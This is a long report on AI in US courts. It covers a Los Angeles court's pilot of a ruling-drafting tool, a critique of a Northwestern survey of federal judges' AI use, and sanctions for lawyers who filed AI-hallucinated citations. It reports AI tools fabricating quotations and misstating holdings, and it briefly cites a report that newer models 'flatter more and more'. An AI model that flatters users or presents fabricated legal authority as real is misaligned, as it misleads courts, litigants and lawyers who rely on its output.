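The Los Angeles contract includes a plan to test the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. The contract allows the tool to be used on two kinds of criminal motion. In a motion to suppress, a defendant asks the judge to exclude evidence, usually arguing that the police obtained it illegally. In a motion for post-conviction relief, a convicted person asks the court to reopen the case. As of May 2026, the court had not started using the tool for either kind of motion.

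At a luncheon in March, Yvette Verastegui and Olivia Rosales, two judges who lead the court's criminal branch, told colleagues that the tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act. That 2020 law lets people challenge a conviction or sentence if they believe racial bias affected it. Prisoners send their petitions straight to the court, and a judge decides which should go further. One judge who was there said the tool could produce a tentative decision for the screening judge to consider.

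If the software misreads a Racial Justice Act petition, the prisoner might have no one to point out the error, because the court appoints a lawyer only after finding some merit in the petition. In a civil case, lawyers for both sides can challenge a tentative ruling.

Klapper and Slayton denied that the court had any plans to use the tool this way. A spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits it, "but that possibility has not commenced in any way." The contract doesn't contradict their denials, but Klapper himself had brought up the Racial Justice Act in emails to Riverside officials, as an example of work that might "generate the most pain". He proposed starting with a common civil motion and then expanding quickly.

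Riverside's Sarah Hodgson answered that the most laborious civil motions included those over discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) and attorney fees. For criminal cases, the court suggested concentrating on those with the largest paper records, such as parole revocations and death penalty habeas petitions, in which a condemned prisoner challenges the conviction or sentence. Software that digests documents should save the most time on these cases, but mistakes in death penalty cases are also among the most serious a court can make. Galkin later said that the court didn't know whether it would expand the pilot.

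The prosecution and the defence both have objections. Hochman said that an AI error in a criminal case could put the wrong person in prison or let a guilty one go. He would rather courts used AI for low-level, repetitive tasks. Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a deputy public defender who specialises in Racial Justice Act cases, said that using the tool on petitions under the Act would border on unethical, because they depend on racial undertones that AI can't grasp. She probably underrates current models, which are good at picking up undertones. A harder problem is that models learn from human writing, which contains the prejudices the Act is supposed to root out.

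Klapper said that he was more hesitant about criminal work than civil work, and that any Racial Justice Act module would need bias testing and the court's help in designing it.

### What the courts know about accuracy

Learned Hand says it tests its product for accuracy and bias, but it had not published the results when CalMatters investigated. Klapper doesn't claim the software is unbiased, but he said "we can test it and people have tested it" and called that an advantage over humans.

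He has a point, because a tester can run the same motion through the software twice, changing only a party's name, and compare the two drafts. Nobody can do that with a judge, who would remember the first version. But litigants and other courts thinking of buying the product can't evaluate the result of a test they haven't seen.

The Los Angeles court evaluates the tool every quarter. A spokesperson said the court holds the software to the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. The court has not said how many errors would be too many. It also declined to describe in detail how it would decide whether the tool was safe for criminal and family cases. Samantha Jessner, the Los Angeles judge who chairs the court system's Judicial Technology Advisory Committee, said she had only recently learned that the tool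 might spread beyond civil cases.

Schwartz, the trial judge with about 930 civil cases, is open to courts using this kind of software, and discloses that she used legal AI tools to prepare her column on the subject. But she wrote in July 2026 that early reporting on the pilots did not show courts publicly addressing which safeguards would apply, or whether judges would independently evaluate the briefs and evidence. She wants courts to use only tools validated for the specific judicial task, and to keep measuring their accuracy, their effect on different groups and what happens to the rulings on appeal. She would also limit the software to the case record and the relevant law, so that it couldn't bring in facts from its training data.

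Learned Hand's links and citation checks partly meet that last requirement. Outsiders would need test results to judge whether the product meets the others, and neither the company nor the two courts appear to have published any by early December 2026.

For now, a judge who wants help can use a fast public chatbot, wait for a slower legal tool or hope for a place in a vendor's pilot. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) calls these options unsatisfactory and proposes a secure sandbox, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could test the most advanced models. Erica Yew told the Stanford audience that the National Center for State Courts had already built a similar practice environment, where judges can try AI tools before using them in court.

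## What did the Northwestern survey find about federal judges?

Harry Surden's figure of over 60 percent comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), and it is accurate for the 112 judges who answered the survey. But most of those judges use AI rarely or never, and slightly fewer than half said they used it at all when the researchers asked about tasks instead of products. Another 390 judges received the survey but didn't answer.

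Four of the survey's five authors are at Northwestern University: Daniel Linna, who directs the law school's technology programme; V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist; and two students, Anika Jaitley and Siyu Tao. The fifth is Xavier Rodriguez, a federal district judge in Texas. A New York City Bar Association subcommittee collaborated on the survey, which came out on 30 March 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Judges Are Split on AI Use* (2026). The panel took place 17 days later.

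Rodriguez is enthusiastic about AI. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that before a hearing, he has an AI tool build a timeline of the case from the filings, which he says would take his law clerks up to an hour. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling once he has decided the case. In the journal *Judicature*, Rodriguez (2026) describes testing the tools on summaries of evidence and draft findings of fact, and warns other judges to be careful about uploading confidential data. He also helped found the Judicial AI Consortium, which tries to fill the gaps in judges' training, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026).

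Rodriguez's involvement probably didn't affect the answers much. The questionnaire's welcome page named Linna and Subrahmanian but not him, and only the Northwestern researchers saw the raw replies.

### Whom the researchers asked

There is no definitive list of federal judges, so the researchers compiled one from Ballotpedia, a commercial almanac and the Federal Judicial Center's directory. It had 1,738 judges in active service as of August 2025. The researchers then drew a stratified random sample by sorting the judges into groups and picking about 29 percent of each group at random.

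| Kind of judge | Active | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Had used a listed AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 319 | 92 | 31 | 33.7% | 20 of 31 |
| Magistrate | 612 | 177 | 32 | 18.1% | 20 of 32 |
| District | 630 | 182 | 43 | 23.6% | 23 of 43 |
| Appeals | 177 | 51 | 6 | 11.8% | 6 of 6 |
| Total | 1,738 | 502 | 112 | 22.3% | 69 of 112 |

More than half the judges on the list are bankruptcy or magistrate judges, who serve fixed terms and don't need a presidential nomination. Magistrate judges do much of the early work in district courts, such as bail hearings, search warrants and disputes over evidence. For readers who take "federal judges" to mean district judges with lifetime appointments, the relevant figure is the 53 percent in the district row who had used a tool. The researchers left out the Supreme Court and judges on senior status, who are semi-retired but often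 still hear cases.

Linna told Northwestern University that, as far as the team knew, this was the first random-sample study of federal judges' AI use. Random selection avoids the problem with the National Center for State Courts' interviews, which covered only early adopters. But the results could still be skewed if the judges who answered differ from those who didn't.

The researchers emailed a notice on 1 December 2025, sent the five-minute survey the next day, then sent three reminders and closed the survey on 19 December. They got 100 complete replies and eight nearly complete ones. Another four judges emailed instead of taking the survey to say they didn't use AI in their work, and the researchers counted them as non-users. Without those four, the headline figure would have been 64 percent.

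### Which tools, and how often

The survey listed 12 products and asked how often the judges used each one in their work. The researchers classified judges by how often they used their most-used product. Six judges (5.4 percent) used at least one product daily and another 19 (17.0 percent) weekly, a combined 22.4 percent in the paper. Another 22 used one monthly and 22 rarely, while 43 (38.4 percent) had never used any of them. The 61.6 percent in the headline represents the 69 judges who had used at least one product, almost a third of whom chose "rarely".

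| Product | Judges who had used it, of 112 | Weekly or daily |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI research | 43 (38%) | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 32 (29%) | 5 |
| CoCounsel | 23 (21%) | 9 |
| Copilot | 17 (15%) | 3 |
| Gemini | 17 (15%) | 3 |
| Lexis+ AI or Protégé | 9 (8%) | 2 |
| Grok | 5 (4%) | 1 |
| Perplexity | 3 (3%) | 0 |
| Claude | 1 (1%) | 0 |

One judge had used Vincent AI, and none had used Harvey or Legora, two products popular with law firms. The only judge who used Claude reported using it "rarely", although some of the San Diego judges Campos polled use it to check child support calculations.

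Jaitley and colleagues think judges favour legal-specific tools because they know the vendors and consider the products reliable. Convenience probably matters too, since these tools are part of research services that chambers already use. Even so, Wu cites a 2024 Stanford study in which AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17 to 33 percent of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since then.

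The judges used AI more outside work, where 38 percent used it daily or weekly. Those who used it more outside work also tended to use it more at work. The researchers report a p-value of about four in a million, meaning that a link this strong would almost never appear by chance if the two were unrelated. The link is hardly surprising, but the p-value is less reliable than it looks because the test spread 108 judges over 25 combinations of answers, or about four judges per combination.

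By subtraction, 17 of the 39 judges who never used a listed tool at work used AI in their private lives, so unfamiliarity can't be why they avoided it at work. One judge who used AI every day for general questions wrote, "I do not ever use AI to work on my cases."

### What judges use AI for

The researchers also gave the judges a list of tasks and asked which ones they used AI for. Of the 110 who answered, 33 (30.0 percent) chose legal research and 17 (15.5 percent) chose reviewing documents. Eight judges used AI to summarise text or audio, and eight used it to draft letters, articles and other documents that don't go into a case file. Six used it to prepare timelines, as Rodriguez does.

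Only two judges (1.8 percent) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and three (2.7 percent) used it to edit them. By this measure, Rodriguez's use of AI to draft rulings is rare among his colleagues.

Two judges (1.8 percent) said they used AI to "make decisions", and five (4.5 percent) said they used it to "inform decisions". The survey had no follow-up question about what they meant. A judge who ticked "make decisions" could have meant asking a chatbot who should win a case, or using AI for a minor administrative choice. Because only two judges gave that answer, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 6.4 percent, or roughly 4 to 110 judges nationwide.

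Legal research affects rulings. If a judge asks Westlaw's AI for the leading cases on a point and builds an opinion around them, AI has helped shape the result, but the judge could still leave "inform decisions" unticked. Thomsen (2026), in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, was therefore too reassuring in taking the low numbers to mean that the vast majority of judges keep AI away from their rulings.

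The paper also groups the tasks into broader categories. The "decision making" category covers 10.9 percent of judges, but it includes preparing questions for a hearing, and at least five of the 12 judges in the category must have ticked only that task. The document tasks together cover 31.8 percent, slightly more than legal research.

### Why the share of users depends on the question

Of the 110 judges, 56 (51 percent) ticked "I don't use AI in my work", the last option on the list of tasks. Fifteen of those 56 had just said that they used at least one of the listed products in their work: seven rarely, five monthly and three weekly.

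In the survey, 69 of 112 judges (62 percent) reported using AI when asked about products, but only 54 of 110 (49 percent) did when asked about tasks. Based on the question about tasks, a newspaper could have reported just as accurately that most of the judges who answered don't use AI.

Jaitley and colleagues suggest that the 15 judges may have made a mistake, used AI too seldom to think of it, or both. Infrequent use could easily explain the seven who chose "rarely", but not the three who use a product every week. They may not have thought of Westlaw's search features as AI, or may have taken "my work" to mean deciding cases.

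Even some of the 54 judges don't seem to use AI on cases. Fifteen judges described an "other" use, and at least five of those uses were unrelated to a case. One judge used Copilot to look up the history of a visiting jurist's country. Another used ChatGPT to understand the technology and added, "I do not use it in my work." Both count as users on either question, while a judge who uses Westlaw's AI every week but ticked the last box does not.

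The researchers chose not to define AI. One judge asked whether text prediction counted, and another wrote of looking at Gemini's answer when it "pops up" during a Google search. Looking at that answer is technically AI use, but it is very different from how Rodriguez might start on a request for summary judgment in an age discrimination case. He described to Wu "uploading everything" and then asking the tool to find statements that seem discriminatory.

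The 62 percent figure better reflects the share of these judges who had at least tried the products. The 49 percent figure is closer to the share who relied on AI in their work, but it may still be too high, because more than half of the 54 judges ticked only one task.

### How far off the figure could be

With only 112 replies, the researchers put the margin of error from chance at about 9 points, at a 95 percent confidence level. If they repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95 in 100 of the ranges calculated this way would include the true figure. For the question about products, the range is about 53 to 71 percent, so users are a majority even at the low end. For the question about tasks, it is about 40 to 58 percent, so users may or may not be a majority.

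The margins of error are wider for each type of judge than for the whole sample. Among district judges, 53 percent had used an AI tool, with a margin of about 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 39 to 68 percent. All six appeals judges who responded had used one, but six are too few to represent all 177.

These margins are valid only if the judges who replied were a random selection of those invited. The 22 percent who replied chose to answer, so non-response bias could be a much bigger source of error than chance. The share of users among all 502 judges could be anywhere from 14 percent (69 judges), if none of the 390 who didn't reply had ever used a listed tool, to 91 percent (459 judges), if all of them had.

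Neither 14 percent nor 91 percent is likely to be right. The low figure requires that none of the 390 judges who didn't answer the email survey, which went out in the weeks before Christmas, had used ChatGPT or Westlaw's AI at work even once. The high figure requires that every non-user replied, but many judges with no interest in AI presumably deleted the email.

Whether "most federal judges" is accurate depends on the 390 judges in the sample who did not respond. Users would still be a majority of the sample if at least 183 of those judges, or 47 percent, had used a listed tool. If the rate among non-respondents was ten points lower than among respondents, the overall figure would be 54 percent. If it was half the respondents' rate, the overall figure would be 38 percent, and "most federal judges" would be wrong.

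Jaitley and colleagues don't claim to know in which direction the survey results are biased. Judges who use AI may have been more likely to reply because the subject interested them, or less likely because they preferred not to reveal their use. People with strong views for or against AI may also have been more likely to reply. Respondents may have exaggerated their use to seem modern or understated it to seem traditional.

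Judges who used AI had good reason to be discreet about it. The survey promised confidentiality but required an email address, and it went out in the same year that Wingate and Neals had to withdraw their opinions. One judge wrote that the recent errors in judges' opinions were a reason not to explore AI further for now. A judge who was quietly using ChatGPT to draft orders might well have ignored the survey. But few of the judges who replied seem to have held strong views on AI. Only 27 percent called themselves "very" optimistic or "very" concerned about its potential for the judiciary.

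The uneven response rates in the table matter less. Weighting each kind of judge by its actual number gives 63 percent, or 59 percent without the appeals judges. The paper doesn't compare the judges who replied at once with those who needed reminders, which would be a better test because late respondents often resemble people who never respond.

The survey is decent evidence that around half of active federal judges, and quite possibly more, had tried one of these products at work by the end of 2025. It is weaker evidence for the claim in Thomsen's headline. Axios more carefully attributed the 60 percent to the "112 judges surveyed".

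### State judges and newer evidence

The survey can't be used to estimate how many state judges use AI, because the researchers didn't ask any. California alone has slightly more trial judgeships than there are federal judges on the researchers' list. The Jaitley paper notes that states differ in their AI rules, tools and funding, any of which could change how judges behave. Federal judges' extra clerks could raise or lower the figure, since clerks make AI less necessary but may also use it for the judge.

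State courts may also use different products. Respondents to the Thomson Reuters Institute's 2026 survey favoured public tools over legal-specific ones, the reverse of the federal pattern. The state judges and clerks also reported more use of AI for legal research than the federal judges did, but the two figures are hard to compare because the state one includes clerks and is more recent.

No newer survey of federal judges had appeared by early December 2026. Federal judges' use of AI has probably grown since the Northwestern survey, because some respondents were still waiting for permission or access. One said the district had no approved tools yet, but chambers would use them once it did. Another, who had no staff, wanted to use AI on Lexis or Westlaw, "but that is not yet allowed." The Northwestern team plans to continue and expand its research on courts.

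### Rules for clerks

Neals and Wingate both traced their faulty opinions to staff, so staff use of AI matters as well as the judge's own. In the survey, 39.8 percent of judges said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, about ten percentage points more than said they did so themselves. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) incorrectly reported that judges used AI slightly more than their staff.

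The true figure for staff is probably higher, because clerks can use AI without telling the judge. Some judges admitted that they didn't know whether their clerks used it. Another judge described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The AI's memo cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake. The judge didn't know which tool the clerk had used.

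The judges had no common approach to staff use:

| Policy in chambers | Share of 108 judges |
|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% |
| Permitted | 25.9% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% |
| No official policy | 24.1% |

The remaining judges had nobody working in their chambers. About a quarter of magistrate and district judges banned AI, compared with 6.7 percent of bankruptcy judges.

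The judges' comments make these categories much less clear. One judge who "permitted and encouraged" AI allowed it only within Westlaw or Lexis, and only to summarise large amounts of material. Another who "formally prohibited" AI let clerks use Westlaw's AI for legal research, which arguably gave them more freedom than the first judge's clerks had. The researchers concede that "discouraged but not formally prohibited" was ambiguous.

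In the comments, judges more often drew the line between research and writing. Many let clerks use AI to find cases or get an overview of an unfamiliar subject but not to draft opinions, and many required clerks to verify the results. One judge called citing hallucinated cases "a terminable offense". Another let the clerks try CoCounsel, then banned AI for research and decisions after the whole team agreed the risks outweighed the benefits. A third had no official policy and said it didn't matter whether people used AI, books or a cousin, as long as the result was correct.

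### Training

Of the 108 judges who answered the question, 42 recalled court administrators offering them AI training, and 31 of those 42 attended. Another 49 (about 45 percent) said they had received no offer, and 17 weren't sure. The paper says most judges had not been offered training, but that is true only if at least six of the 17 unsure judges are counted as having received no offer.

The high attendance suggests that many judges want training, though judges who answered a survey about AI may be more interested in it than most. District judges were the least likely to have attended, at 16.7 percent, compared with 40.0 percent of magistrate judges and 36.7 percent of bankruptcy judges. The survey had no questions about what the training covered or whether it helped.

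Training was still patchy six months later, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). Rodriguez said each of the 94 federal districts was responsible for its own AI policy, so judges in neighbouring districts may get quite different instructions.

### Hopes and concerns

The judges were almost evenly split on AI's potential for the judiciary, with 47 optimistic, 45 concerned and 16 neutral. Most chose the milder options. LawNext reports that 13.0 percent were very optimistic, 30.6 percent somewhat optimistic, 27.8 percent somewhat concerned and 13.9 percent very concerned. Bankruptcy judges were the most likely to use AI at least weekly, but half of them were concerned and only 40 percent were optimistic. Only 30 bankruptcy judges answered, so the difference could be chance.

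Judges who were optimistic about AI mostly hoped to save time on long documents. One praised its ability to find specific testimony in trial transcripts, and others wanted help with timelines and routine orders. But one judge who was neutral about AI had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified. This kind of mistake can be harder to catch than a fake case, because someone may have to read the transcript to notice it.

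Several judges worried that relying on AI would erode skills. One very concerned respondent argued that judges and clerks need "a diet of research and analysis" to keep thinking critically. Another pointed out that the undergraduates of 2025 will be law clerks by 2030. Rodriguez, by contrast, thinks his clerks would be "wasting" their time on chronologies that AI can produce instantly. But a clerk who builds a chronology by hand also learns what is in the file, and may then notice if the AI's version leaves something out.

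Judges repeatedly mentioned self-represented litigants. A somewhat optimistic judge complained that these litigants now regularly use AI to produce long filings that "look sophisticated but are often frivolous", which multiplies the work for chambers. A neutral judge expected the most aggressive of them to churn out motions, but also worried that ordinary people trying to do the right thing might not realise that a brief that looks good to them is badly wrong about the law.

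Other judges saw ways AI could help. One said it would be "amazing" if AI could decipher handwritten filings from people without lawyers, and another wanted courts to consider how AI could improve access to justice. In principle, the same tool could help a prisoner write a clearer complaint and help the judge read it.

One judge, probably a bankruptcy judge judging by the caseload, had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time. This judge was unlikely to spot citations to invented cases in lawyers' briefs unless the opposing lawyer pointed them out. If the other side has no lawyer, there may be nobody to do that. The judge disliked sanctioning lawyers more than any other part of the job, but thought that those who fail to check their AI's work generally deserve stiff penalties.

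## What happens to lawyers who file fabricated citations?

Most American lawyers caught filing fabricated citations seem to avoid a fine, but a few have lost their pay, their client or more than $100,000. The lawyer in the panel's main example lost his pay and his client.

### A brief called "CoCounsel Skill Results"

That case is *United States v. Farris* (2026). The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, issued the opinion on 3 April, 13 days before the panel. The judges dealt only with the lawyer's conduct and left the appeal undecided. Saxena's article misnames the case "Johnson-Ferris" and wrongly reports that the court vacated the result.

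John Farris pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case in Kentucky. The trial judge found that he had played a leading role, which raises the sentence that federal guidelines recommend. Farris appealed against that finding. He couldn't afford a lawyer, so a public programme paid for Steven Howe to represent him.

Howe's main brief reached the court as a file named "CoCounsel Skill Results", which made the judges suspect that Thomson Reuters' AI tool had written it. When they checked the brief, they found three quotations that do not appear in the sources Howe cited, although the sources themselves exist. He attributed one to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines and the other two to earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, *United States v. Washington* and *United States v. Anthony*. The judges looked for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so Howe did not seem to have just mixed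 up his references.

Howe also misdescribed both decisions. He wrote that the court had reversed a sentence increase in *Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *Anthony*, the court threw out an increase over a narrow question of counting that had nothing to do with Farris. Howe quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant in *Anthony* had directed or supervised anyone, but that defendant had conceded that he had.

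On 23 February the court ordered Howe to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to say who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI, and how the citations had been checked. Howe admitted the errors and took responsibility. A member of his staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to get a first draft, which he then worked on for six hours. He did the same for his reply brief, which repeated two of the false quotations. He said that his office had acquired CoCounsel only in August 2025 and that he had never been disciplined in his 40-year career.

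The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal and removed him from the case. It sent the opinion to its chief judge, who could start disciplinary proceedings, and to the Kentucky Bar Association. It also told the clerk to find Farris a new lawyer, lock Howe's briefs and restart the briefing. Farris had to wait longer to learn whether his sentence was too high, although nobody suggested he had any part in the errors.

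### Do specialised tools solve the problem?

*Farris* casts some doubt on Erica Yew's prediction that fabricated citations will become less common as tools become more specialised. CoCounsel is designed for legal work and comes from the company that owns Westlaw, one of the two main American case databases. The judges warned that the risks remain even when a tool comes from a trusted legal technology provider.

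But the case also partly supports her. Howe misquoted real decisions, whereas the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, cited decisions that no court ever issued. CoCounsel at least didn't invent a case, but errors about real cases can be harder to catch. Nicholas Bobb points out in *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (2026) that a brief with a familiar citation may pass a casual review with the false quotation unnoticed.

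Other cases show the same pattern. Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists *USA v. Burke*, a 2025 Florida prosecution in which a defence lawyer used Westlaw's AI tools and a version of ChatGPT. The motion contained 13 false quotations from cases but, judging by Charlotin's entry, did not cite any invented cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (M. Mikail Demir, 2026) reports that in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, which a federal court in New York decided in October 2026, the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

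The Stanford study by Varun Magesh and others, which found errors in 17 to 33 percent of queries, tested products from 2024. The newer measurements cover research systems and general-purpose models, so they are only indirect evidence about the products lawyers buy.

The eight systems tested in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) are the closest to a legal research product. Like CoCounsel, each system searched a body of law before its language model answered. The 317 questions covered the European Union's data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8 and 48 percent of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence didn't support.

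The best system used GPT-5 and made such errors in 8 percent of answers on the civil code and 20 percent on data protection. When the researchers kept GPT-5 but changed the search method, the rates rose to 22 and 36 percent. So two products built on the same model could differ a lot in reliability, and the specialised engineering that Yew is counting on matters. The exact percentages deserve some caution because, for several systems, the count of claims contradicted by the evidence was higher than the broader count that should include them. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, was also a year old by then.

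General-purpose models have not improved steadily at avoiding fabricated citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. They looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted those where the case didn't exist or the name belonged to a different case. The rate fell from around 25 percent in early models to 1.23 percent in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 percent in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so a lawyer had more to check.

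Gubailovsky later reported in the Russian outlet TechInsider (*AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*) that Stanford researchers found the newest models almost never cite works that don't exist. That would support Yew's prediction about invented citations, though for a different reason, since the improvement came from better models in general.

Misstated holdings seem harder to eliminate. Demir took passages from court opinions, removed the description of what a cited case had decided, and asked models to pick the right description from five options. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right description with a wrong one, making "none of these" the correct answer. Six general-purpose models still picked a wrong description in 38 to 86 percent of these questions. Most were small, cheap models using little reasoning, and the strongest models would probably do better.

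Demir also tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. It picked a wrong description in 30 percent of the same questions, but it also answered "none of these" to 26 percent of the questions that did have a right answer. Accepting the best general-purpose model's answer only when a model of Jev's type gave the same answer cut wrong citations by half. Checking a model's answers with a second, specialised model may therefore help more than using a writing tool marketed for legal work.

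### How many cases are there?

According to Saxena, Surden said there had been at least 1,000 incidents in federal courts. The figure probably comes from Charlotin's database, but it doesn't match the database's count for federal courts.

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods. He also includes some cases where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Most entries involve fake citations, but others involve misrepresented cases or repealed laws. The list leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed or that a judge dealt with informally. An entry may record only a warning, so his total is not a count of sanctions.

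UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives his American figures for the start of June, along with the number of decisions to which the two main legal databases had attached a warning about unverifiable citations:

| Early June 2026 | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

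All three federal counts were well below 1,000 seven weeks after the panel. Surden may have given a total for all American courts or for the whole world, which Saxena then attributed to federal courts, or Surden may have made the mistake himself. If the federal share of Charlotin's list stayed the same, the federal count would have reached 1,000 around October. The true number of incidents, including those that no judge wrote about, could easily have exceeded 1,000 by April, but no count supported that figure.

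By mid-June, Charlotin had recorded 1,600 cases from 35 countries, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The United States had 1,116, followed by Canada with 173, Australia with 74 and Britain with 59. Charlotin says his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there, so these counts exaggerate how much worse American filings are.

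Most of the American filers had no lawyer. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October and counted 885 entries for self-represented litigants out of 1,492, or 59 percent, and 587 for lawyers. A week later, Demir counted 933 entries, out of 2,203 worldwide, that cited a real authority for a point it didn't support, the kind of error Howe made with *Washington*.

Robert (2026) reported the latest total, 2,334 cases, on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first 54 days of the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

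He may be right, but the fall is probably less steep than it looks. Charlotin depends partly on people sending him cases, so the counts for recent months will probably rise. Judges may also have stopped writing at length about an error that no longer surprises them. Even so, there had already been 1,390 cases in 2026, compared with 944 in all earlier years. Charlotin doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered". The total of 2,334 is tiny next to the roughly 100 million cases that state courts handle each year, although most of those never involve a legal brief.

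### From a scolding to a five-figure fine

Three weeks before *Farris*, different judges of the Sixth Circuit imposed a much harsher penalty on two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. Their client, Glenn Whiting, had sued over an incident at a city fireworks show, and the dispute led to three appeals. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.*, Judge John Bush (2026) lists more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in the briefs, leaving out anything that might have been a typo or sloppiness.

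The court told the lawyers to produce the cases they had cited and say whether they had used AI. They replied that the order was void because a clerk had signed it, and accused the court of harassment. They never said whether they had used AI, and the court punished them without finding out. It fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered them jointly to pay the other side's reasonable legal fees for all three appeals and double its court costs. It also referred them for possible discipline.

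Irion and Egli had made their own situation worse. They were already appealing against earlier sanctions, and both had previously been in trouble for lack of candour with a court. A federal trial court suspended Irion for five years during the briefing. Bush wrote that most lawyers who submit fake cases apologise, but these two "scolded this court".

The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, was far gentler in *Dec v. Mullin* on 30 March. A lawyer for Danuta Dec, a Polish citizen seeking an immigration waiver, had cited two non-existent cases and a false quotation. According to the National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026), the lawyer denied using AI and later explained that she had copied the passage from another brief she could no longer find. She apologised for not checking it. The lawyer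 was a former chief federal immigration judge, and the court found her denial "plausible", according to Bott's *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief* (2026). The court only admonished her.

Bobb attributes the difference between *Farris* and *Dec* to the harm done. Dec's lawyer put her fake citations in a section on the standard of review (how closely an appeals court examines the decision below), and they did not affect the outcome. Howe misdescribed precedents central to his client's argument and delayed a criminal appeal. That explanation is reasonable, but luck also played a part, because a lawyer who copies unchecked text has little control over whether the errors fall in a passage that matters.

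The Seventh Circuit can also be strict. About two months after *Dec*, it fined another immigration lawyer $5,000 for two briefs "riddled with" ChatGPT's fabrications, as Sawicki (2026) reports in *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*. It also referred the matter to the Illinois body that disciplines lawyers. The colleague who had written the brief got only an admonishment, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026).

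The leading California case is *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided by the state's Court of Appeal in September 2025. Most of the case quotations in the lawyer's opening brief were fabricated, and the court fined him $10,000. It said that no lawyer should file a citation, from AI or any other source, without having personally read and verified it. Bush quoted that rule in *Whiting*.

Courts have usually been more lenient with people who have no lawyer, and many of them receive only a warning. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit wrote that AI has "great promise" for people who can't afford a lawyer, though they must still avoid misrepresentations, according to Bott's *7th Circ. Cautions Pro Se Litigants To Avoid AI-Induced Errors* (2026). On 27 August 2026, however, a California appeals court ordered a self-represented husband and wife to pay the other side's legal fees on appeal for relying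 on non-existent authorities and fabricated quotations. The trial court will set the amount, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026). Lawyers charge the same hourly rate when the opponent has no lawyer, so the couple's bill could exceed most of the fines that lawyers have paid.

The usual penalty is smaller than prominent cases suggest. Vaquill counted 587 American entries for lawyers, and only 158 of them, or 27 percent, record a payment of more than a dollar. The median of those payments was $3,000, including awards of the other side's fees. The largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the judge found that the lawyers had tried to cover up the problem by deleting fake cases while leaving the legal claims in place. About a fifth of all the entries record a professional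 sanction. Some of the rest may have led to penalties later, because courts often order a lawyer to explain before deciding on a punishment.

### Who pays for the checking?

Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, so an opponent who spends hours searching for a case that doesn't exist has to ask the court to make the other side pay for that time. Those hours can cost far more than a fine. In *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, a Colorado case on Charlotin's list, a lawyer paid a $3,000 fine and then another $25,000 in costs.

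The opponent may also lose the right to recover fees if its lawyers fail to check the citations. In *Noland*, the court refused to award the other side its fees because its lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications until the court pointed them out. The ABA Journal reports that a federal court in Mississippi has also faulted lawyers for missing an opponent's fake citations. The Seventh Circuit did the same in *Dec*, writing that the government lawyers' failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree", according to EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026).

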